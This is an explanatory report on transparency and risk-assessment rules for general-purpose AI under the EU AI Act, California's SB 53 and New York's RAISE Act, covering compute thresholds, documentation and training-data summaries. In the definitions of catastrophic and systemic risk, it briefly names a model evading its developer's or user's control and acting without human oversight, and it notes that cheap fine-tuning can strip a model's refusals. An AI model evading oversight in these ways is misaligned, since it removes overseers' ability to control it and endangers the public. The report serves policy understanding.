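# Transparency and Risk-Assessment Rules for General-Purpose AI: What They Require and What They Leave Out

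## What these rules are and where they came from

Transparency and risk-assessment rules for general-purpose AI are laws that require the companies behind the most capable AI models to disclose information about those models and assess the harm the models might do. The three main examples are the chapter on general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (better known as SB 53), and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). Each applies to the developer, the company that trains a model and offers it, which EU law calls the "provider". Much of what the laws require began as voluntary practice among the largest developers.

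### Why the rules attach to the model

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into a variety of other systems. Familiar examples are the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which other companies can also build into their own products. California and New York regulate only the largest such models, which they call frontier models and identify by the amount of computation used to train them.

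Product-safety law normally starts from how a product will be used. The parts of the AI Act that deal with finished AI systems depend heavily on a system's "intended purpose", the use its provider has in mind, as described in instructions, sales material and technical documents. Article 3 defines both misuse and performance by reference to that purpose. This works for software that ranks job applicants, because inspectors know what the software is for and can check whether it does the job fairly. They lack that starting point with a general-purpose model, because customers decide most of its uses after release. A model that explains virology to students may also help somebody make a pathogen more dangerous. Legislators therefore attached the rules to the model and its developer. This let the rules apply without a defined purpose, but it is still hard to set a pass mark for a product without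 knowing what people will do with it.

### Four ways to regulate a model

A government can regulate a general-purpose AI model in roughly four ways. It can require disclosure, which means the developer publishes certain facts or gives them to an authority, and other people draw their own conclusions. It can require the developer to look for dangers and reduce them, but mostly let the developer choose the tests and decide how much risk is too much. It can set fixed safety limits for every company, so that developers no longer make that decision. Or it can require approval before release, as governments do with new medicines.

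EU legislators used all four in the AI Act. The Act's list of prohibited practices is a set of fixed limits. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, added a ban on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies if that is the system's purpose or if its provider has not put adequate safeguards in place. The Act also requires an outside body to assess some high-risk systems before they go on sale. These limits and approvals apply to finished systems. For general-purpose models, the Act relies on disclosure and a duty to assess and manage risk, as do the two American laws. None of the three laws limits how capable or dangerous a model may be, or requires developers to get permission before releasing one.

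New York comes closest to requiring a licence, though its rule is more like company registration. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that gave the RAISE Act its present form, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and the text gives officials no power to reject one because a model is dangerous.

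The EU and California also combine disclosure and risk management differently. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* directly requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), to assess and mitigate the risks they find, to report serious incidents, and to keep the model secure. SB 53 gets to something similar indirectly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for state legislators, called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that it prescribed no particular standards and required developers only to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

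*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the statute's text in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, requires a large developer to implement and comply with the safety framework it publishes. This framework is the developer's own written policy on severe risks, and publishing it makes following it a legal duty. The weak point is that the developer writes the framework. It must address ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside assessors, but the developer chooses the thresholds and can limit its obligations by promising little.

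### Which risks count

The EU's term is "systemic risk", which Article 3 of the AI Act ties to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A risk is systemic if it is specific to such capabilities, can spread at scale through the chain of companies and products that depend on a model, and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition contains no figures. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over a model, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation and threats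 to fundamental rights.

California and New York use the term catastrophic risk, and they put numbers on it. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. (Summaries sometimes give "50 or more" and "at least $1 billion"; the statutes have "more than" in both places.) The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

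- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), which contains the RAISE Act's definitions, matches California's wording almost exactly. Both states exclude risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. Neither counts a fall in share value as property damage.

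The two definitions differ greatly. A model that manipulated voters across Europe could pose a systemic risk under the European definition, but the American definition does not cover political harm. On a plain reading, it also excludes a hundred separate AI-run thefts of $50 million each, because no single incident exceeds $1 billion.

### From company promises to the EU's Code of Practice

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leading developers promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks for severe risks, but the promises were not legally binding. California's legislature later justified SB 53 partly by finding that the major developers had made these frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. New York's legislature adopted nearly the same finding.

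The European Commission's original proposal for an EU AI Act, in 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them in a hurry after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The member states first wanted to extend the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones, while the European Parliament wanted separate duties for what it called foundation models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed untested rules and argued for self-regulation through codes of conduct. The final Act of 2024 is a compromise that sets binding duties in general terms and leaves the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice.

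Thirteen independent experts, chosen by the Commission's AI Office, drafted the Code over several rounds of comment from companies, academics and civil society. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the statutory deadline. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are meant for every developer of a general-purpose model, while the chapter on safety and security is meant only for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

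### What signing the Code gives a developer

The Act's duties bind every developer it covers, whether or not the developer signs the Code. Signing changes how a developer proves that it meets those duties. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for that purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials will focus on whether signatories follow the Code and will give them "increased trust". They also promised that, at the start, they would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

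Adherence to the Code is only evidence that a developer meets its duties, whereas compliance with a harmonised European standard, a technical norm written at the Commission's request, would create a legal presumption that it does. A signatory may also withdraw from the Code at any time.

A developer that does not sign the Code must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. In practice, it has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. A company that rejects the Code may therefore still end up explaining its measures in the Code's terms. It may also face more requests for information and for access to the model for evaluation.

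In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the code without reservation, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that Meta declined to sign in 2025 and had still not signed a year later. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list either.

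The Code is more firmly voluntary now than when those companies made their choice. The original Act allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" across the EU, which would arguably have ruled out other ways of proving compliance. The Digital Omnibus removed that power in July 2026. The Commission may still write common rules itself under *Article 56* of the EU AI Act if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

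### How California and New York dropped their harder rules

California's first attempt, the 2024 bill SB 1047, went well beyond disclosure. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training began, build in a way to shut a model down completely, and undergo an annual independent audit. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of a model's computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Critics objected that the shutdown requirement was technically infeasible and would hinder open-source development.

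Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and convened a working group of experts to give an evidence-based view of where AI was heading. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, summarises the group's June 2025 report as a "trust, but verify" approach that endorsed no particular legislation. Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to write the companies' voluntary commitments into law. He also said that California's disclosures are less detailed than the safety plans companies give privately to an EU agency, but that anyone can read them.

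The legislature narrowed SB 53 further before passing it. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures, leaving only a confidential summary for the state. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, which would have provided much of the verification. Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it or wanted changes. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

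New York repeated the pattern within a few months. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 came close to setting a fixed limit by banning the deployment of a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Someone would have had to decide what was unreasonable, but the developer would not have had the final say. The version introduced in the State Senate in March 2025 set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

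Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), before she and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments repealed the original text entirely, removed the ban on deployment, and cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

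New York kept some strong provisions. Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, singles out the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and the power of New York's Department of Financial Services to make rules. The rule-making power may prove more important, because the department can use it to consider new reporting and publication duties without going back to the legislature.

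In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT's lawyers think the California and New York statutes could be prime targets.

The rules take effect at different times. EU duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes that year as time for developers to work with the AI Office. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

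| Law | Enacted | Date of effect | Risk it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, chapter on general-purpose models | 2024; amended July 2026 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Catastrophic risk |

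## Which models and developers are covered

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover models mainly on the basis of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The two state laws also apply a revenue test for the heavier duties.

| Threshold | Where | What the developer owes |
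|---|---|---|
| Over 10^23 FLOP | EU | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data |
| Over 10^25 FLOP | EU | The above, plus risk assessment, incident reporting and security |
| Over 10^26 FLOP | California, New York | A short public report on each model, and incident reports |
| Over 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in yearly revenue | California, New York | The above, plus a safety framework and published summaries of risk assessments |

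### The two EU thresholds

The lower figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), not the Act. The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. It chose this threshold because a model with about a billion parameters (the values that training adjusts) typically needs that much compute. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets the criterion but is not general-purpose, because it performs only one task. The guidelines do not bind developers or the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

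The Act itself sets the 10^25 threshold. A model above it is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute in advance, and a notification can be due before training ends.

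A developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It must show, for example with benchmark results or forecasts, that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Safeguards are not valid grounds, because the Commission holds that a capable model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks that its developer must manage. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. They end if it accepts the argument, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

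The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The developer may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

### The American thresholds

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) define a frontier model in the same words. The term covers general-purpose models trained on broad data using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run that it intends to take past that threshold.

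The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at $100 million, and lawmakers raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

Revenue shows whether a company can afford compliance, but it is a poor guide to what the company's models can do. A start-up with billions from investors and no product yet could train the world's most capable model and owe only the lighter duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. New York's original text would have covered that company because its test was based on spending. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) gives the old thresholds as more than $5 million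 of compute on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The revenue test closes part of the gap by including affiliates, so a new lab inside a large corporate group is assessed on the group's revenue.

### A worked example

For some large language models of the "dense" kind, which use all their parameters on every piece of text, the Commission's guidelines allow a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

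A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when training adjusts the model. For a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The guidelines also let developers estimate training compute from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed used. In one example, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and runs at 50% of it. At that rate, 16,000 chips would train this model in about 53 days.

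The example's training compute, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is close to the 3.8 × 10^25 that the research group Epoch AI estimates for Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024. This is well over the EU's threshold, so the Act presumes systemic risk. It is only about a third of the American threshold, so neither state law covers the model, however much its developer earns.

Further training could change that. The developer would have to use another 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 1.8 times the compute of the original run, to reach 10^26. By the same rule of thumb, that means about 27 trillion more tokens. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by having its attempts at tasks scored, counts towards the total, so a developer can reach the threshold without starting a new model.

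### When a modifier becomes a developer

When a different company does the extra training, the EU treats it as the developer of the resulting model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is the use of more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 5 trillion tokens. The new developer would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk, although its technical documentation would need to cover only the modification.

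Often the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took. The guidelines then set the line at a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. If the original developer's secrecy left a company unable to estimate the example model's compute, the company would reach the line after modifying the model with about 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 5 trillion.

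The European Commission expects those who modify a model to count as developers only in exceptional circumstances. That spares thousands of small companies a developer's obligations, but compute is a weak test here. The indicative threshold is a third of the model's training compute, and fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. A regulator could still argue that such a change significantly alters systemic risk, but the modifier could cite the threshold in response.

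The American statutes have no equivalent of the one-third rule. DWT reads New York's as excluding companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models. The statutes are less clear about a company that retrains another developer's model, and a court may have to decide whether it is covered. Both statutes refer to the computing power "the person has used", which suggests that only the company's own computing matters, but they also count the original training run towards the model's total.

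### Open-source, academic, older and distilled models

Open-source developers are exempt from some of the EU's rules. They do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of training data, because publishing a model reveals little about either. None of these exemptions apply to models with systemic risk, so the developer of the 400-billion-parameter example would not qualify.

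The Commission also reads "open-source" narrowly. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. A model does not qualify if people can reach it only through the developer's own website with paid advertising. Selling optional support is acceptable. California and New York have no open-source exemption, but few open models come near their 10^26 FLOP threshold.

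New York exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research, along with Empire AI, a research consortium in the state. SB 53 has no such exemption. The EU's definition excludes models used for research before they go on the market.

Models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and their developers do not have to retrain them if that would be impossible or disproportionate. The guidelines treat everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run (the first, broad stage of training) as the same model. A version released in 2026 but built on a 2024 base model could therefore also fall under the 2027 deadline.

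Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which passes on much of the larger model's ability at a far lower cost. New York's original bill covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to the National Law Review. The 2026 amendments removed that clause.

In the EU, a developer does not have to count the compute that trained the larger model. It must count the compute used to generate the training text, including text it discarded, unless that text is publicly accessible. Generating the text adds little to the total. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens for a 30-billion-parameter model, which trains on 15 trillion tokens in all. Generating the text takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP and the training takes 2.7 × 10^24. The total is roughly a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.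 If the developer had instead started from the larger model's weights (its trained parameters), it would have had to count all the compute used to produce them under the guidelines.

### How well compute measures danger

Distillation is one of several reasons to doubt that training compute tracks what a model can do, and another is that developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same compute. Epoch AI tested whether it could infer a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, but it scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it. Across the models tested, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so outsiders cannot reliably check a developer who stays silent or reports a number just under the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with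 a 30% margin of error.

Errors also occur in the other direction, since a model trained with more compute can be worse at some tasks. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was trained with 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 3.6 × 10^25, though both figures are imprecise. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch analyst Josh You said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same article describes GPT-5 as breaking the pattern of each GPT model using about a hundred times the compute of the one before.

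Some compute has moved from training to use, where it does not count towards a training threshold. Reasoning models perform better when they work on a problem for longer before answering, so Epoch AI gave up inferring the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their scores. Specialised models, such as those built only to design proteins or viruses, also fall outside all three laws, whatever their compute, because they are not general enough.

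The reasons for using training compute are mostly practical. A developer knows the figure before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model, and it reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data. Epoch AI, whose data are the basis for much of the criticism, still calls training compute a useful proxy for capability. The Commission calls it imperfect but the most suitable measure at present. This seems right for a first filter, provided that somebody can correct the classification.

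The EU can correct for its compute threshold in both directions, through rebuttal for models above it and designation for models below it. California and New York have neither mechanism, so their regulators cannot bring in a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the states' threshold, or excuse a harmless one above it. California's legislature anticipated the problem. SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need another law.

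### Who can move the thresholds

The Commission can change the EU's thresholds and add benchmarks by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission had not committed to a change, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

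Raising the threshold would keep the list of models short, but it makes sense only if a model poses less risk once newer models surpass it, which is doubtful. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that standard to move as those models improve. A model that could help somebody make a pathogen in 2025 can do so just as well in 2028, when it is far behind the frontier and perhaps below a new threshold.

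In California, only the legislature can change the definitions. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers it covered. The final law instead requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. New York's new office may recommend changes in its yearly reports, starting in 2028.

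### How many models and companies

The number of models above a given compute threshold can only be estimated, because many developers no longer publish their training compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, and the number must be much higher now.

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, from 12 companies including Mistral, ByteDance, Huawei and Saudi Aramco, and another 22 models that might qualify. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens more would pass this threshold within months, so the total seems likely to exceed 50 by the end of 2026. Fewer models would count legally, because not every model is on the EU market and the Commission treats successive versions built on one base as a single model.

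Far fewer models exceed 10^26. Epoch AI estimates 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and about 5 × 10^26 for its successor, Grok 4. These estimates conflict with Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, which says that no model exceeds 10^26. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80.

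Brookings' estimate that SB 53 covers five to eight companies is better supported. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety frameworks, but only six of them are also on Epoch AI's list of developers above the lower, European threshold: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes all of these except Nvidia among companies that published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Allowing for Amazon, Microsoft and one or two large Chinese developers, the heavier American duties probably apply to between five and ten companies.

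## Technical documentation and training-data disclosure

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Only the summary has to be public. Open-source developers are partly exempt from these requirements. California has its own training-data law, AB 2013, which xAI is challenging in court.

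### Who sees the technical documentation

The technical file covers how the developer trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", which allows a small developer to write less. The required contents include the model's intended tasks, architecture and number of parameters. According to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, they also include computing resources, training time and energy consumption.

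*Annex XII* lists what the developer must give companies that build the model into their own products. A company that uses a chatbot model to rank job applicants has its own duties under the Act, and it cannot meet them if it knows nothing about the model. Most of the items are practical, such as the tools needed for integration, the formats and maximum sizes of inputs and outputs, software versions and the licence. The list also covers the type and origin of the training data.

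The Code of Practice combines the two lists in one questionnaire, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which labels each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. The table shows a selection of these items, and its last column shows what the public learns from the training-data summary.

| Item | AI Office, on request | National authorities, on request | Companies building on the model | Public |
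|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model name and EU release date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed | No | No | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range | No |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Training methods and reasons for main choices | Yes | Yes | No | No |
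| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No | One of three broad bands |
| Types and origins of data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with descriptions |
| How the developer obtained and selected data | Yes | Yes | No | In part |
| Checks for bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Under the transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), signatories are supposed to give customers their part of the documentation without being asked. Customers can also request more, and a signatory normally has 14 days to answer. The AI Office gets documentation only by requesting it, and must state its legal basis and purpose and request only what it strictly needs. Until it does, it may know less about a model than the model's customers do. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according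 to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Signatories must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release, so investigators can check what a developer wrote at the time.

The Form requires less than the Act in places. Annex XII entitles customers to the number of parameters, but the Form gives them only a range. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, they would learn that it has between 100 and 500 billion. Article 53 also requires the technical file to include evaluation results, but the Form has no field for them. The Code covers the additional documentation for models with systemic risk in its safety chapter.

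Officials who receive any of this must keep it confidential. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of it, but does not require them to.

### The copyright policy

EU copyright law lets people copy works for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of material) if they have lawful access to the works and the rights holder has not reserved its rights. Article 53 requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting these reservations, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". A common way to reserve rights is through robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that crawlers (programs that collect web pages) should not access.

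The developer must describe in its public summary what it did to respect reservations before and during data collection, though it does not have to publish the policy itself. It must also name the opt-out methods it honoured, which is more useful to a rights holder than a general promise to obey the law.

### What the training-data summary must name

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of the summary. It covers every stage of training and all data, whether or not copyright protects it. A developer must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the EU market, and how much it must disclose depends on where the data came from:

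- **Public datasets:** the name of each "large" one and a link to it, with a general description of the rest. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of the public-dataset material of one type, such as text or images. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, it would have to name any that supplied more than 300 billion.
- **Licensed data:** whether the developer has commercial licences from rights holders, and for which types of content. It does not have to name the rights holders.
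- **Other private datasets:** names only if they are already publicly known, and otherwise a general description.
- **Scraped websites:** the names and behaviour of the crawlers, the dates of collection, the kinds of site, and a list of the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content.
- **User data:** whether the developer trained on it, and which of its products it came from.
- **AI-generated data:** the names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market.

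The rule on domains would require a large developer that scraped 5 million domains to name 500,000 of them. Small and medium-sized companies may stop at 5% of domains or 1,000, whichever is lower, so those that scrape more than 20,000 need to name only 1,000. In either case, a local newspaper or a photographer's website could easily be left off the list.

The Commission limits what developers must disclose mainly to protect trade secrets. Developers do not have to reveal the mix of sources, which competitors would most like to know, and they report the total amount of data only as one of three bands. For text, the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They also do not have to list individual works, because the Act requires only a "summary", which under its preamble should be comprehensive in scope "instead of technically detailed".

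The Commission recommends but does not require that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular site missing from the list. The AI Office can check whether a developer has completed the template correctly, but it will not investigate whether the developer used a particular work.

### What a publisher can learn from OpenAI's summary

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model went on the EU market. A newspaper publisher might read it to find out whether OpenAI used the newspaper's articles.

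The publisher learns that the training text came partly from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and that OpenAI's own crawler is called GPTBot. The publisher can search its server logs for GPTBot's visits and block future ones. OpenAI says it designed GPTBot to respect robots.txt and also takes steps to apply opt-outs to public web datasets, where it can find them. According to the document, OpenAI also used conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings, and data generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

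A publisher cannot find out whether its site is in the training data. The template requires a list of domains, but OpenAI gives only categories, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". It does not say which editions of Common Crawl it used. Even if the publisher found its articles in Common Crawl, it would not know whether OpenAI had filtered them out.

Other answers are also hard to use. The template's question about commercial licences has boxes for yes and no, but OpenAI added and ticked a third box, "Other", and described "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives. The stated period of web collection, approximately March 2013 to May 2026, starts more than two years before OpenAI was founded, and OpenAI does not explain who collected the early material.

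The template calls for domain names, gives "example.com" as an example, and suggests a downloadable file. OpenAI could argue that categories are enough because the Commission's notice describes the domain list as a summary in "narrative form", but that argument seems weak given the template's wording.

A case at the EU's Court of Justice shows why a publisher would want the domain names. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court asked whether training a model on press articles infringes copyright. In a non-binding opinion of 3 November 2026 in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) considered the training questions hypothetical, partly because nothing indicated that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. A list of domains might have supplied that evidence, if the publisher's sites were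 large enough to be on it.

Szpunar did accept the questions about Gemini's use of articles to answer users. The training-data summary would not have helped with those questions, because developers don't have to disclose material that a model retrieves while answering unless the model is also trained on it.

### How many developers have published summaries

In the first months after the duty took effect in August 2025, the largest developers mostly ignored the template. OpenAI, Google and Mistral published short descriptions of their data in other documents, with far less detail than required, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*.

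*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found four public summaries of training content, all from smaller developers, and none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The paper also assesses a similar document that Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model without calling it a public summary.

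The method breaks the template into 242 items. An assessor scores each item 0, 0.5 or 1, weighted by importance, and a second person checks the scores. The weighted scores produce one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether readers can access it and understand it well enough to act on it). Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered the question about whether it used public data in training by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

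Far more summaries appeared once the AI Office could enforce the rules. Maynard, an independent commentator, noted in July 2026 that Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had still not used the template. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the study's authors work, has continued to count the summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave the count on 7 August, five days after enforcement began. By early December the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 summaries and listed 46 models without one. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary in August, but by December ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had them too.

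The count of missing summaries is preliminary and probably overstates the number of legal breaches. Fourteen of the 46 models are Google's, and Google publishes summaries for whole model families. The Commission allows one summary to cover several models if the contents would be identical, though the lab says that models within Google's families differ significantly. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and outsiders cannot tell whether the two share a base model, which would make one summary enough. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that developers might present new models as updates to old ones, which have until August 2027 to comply.

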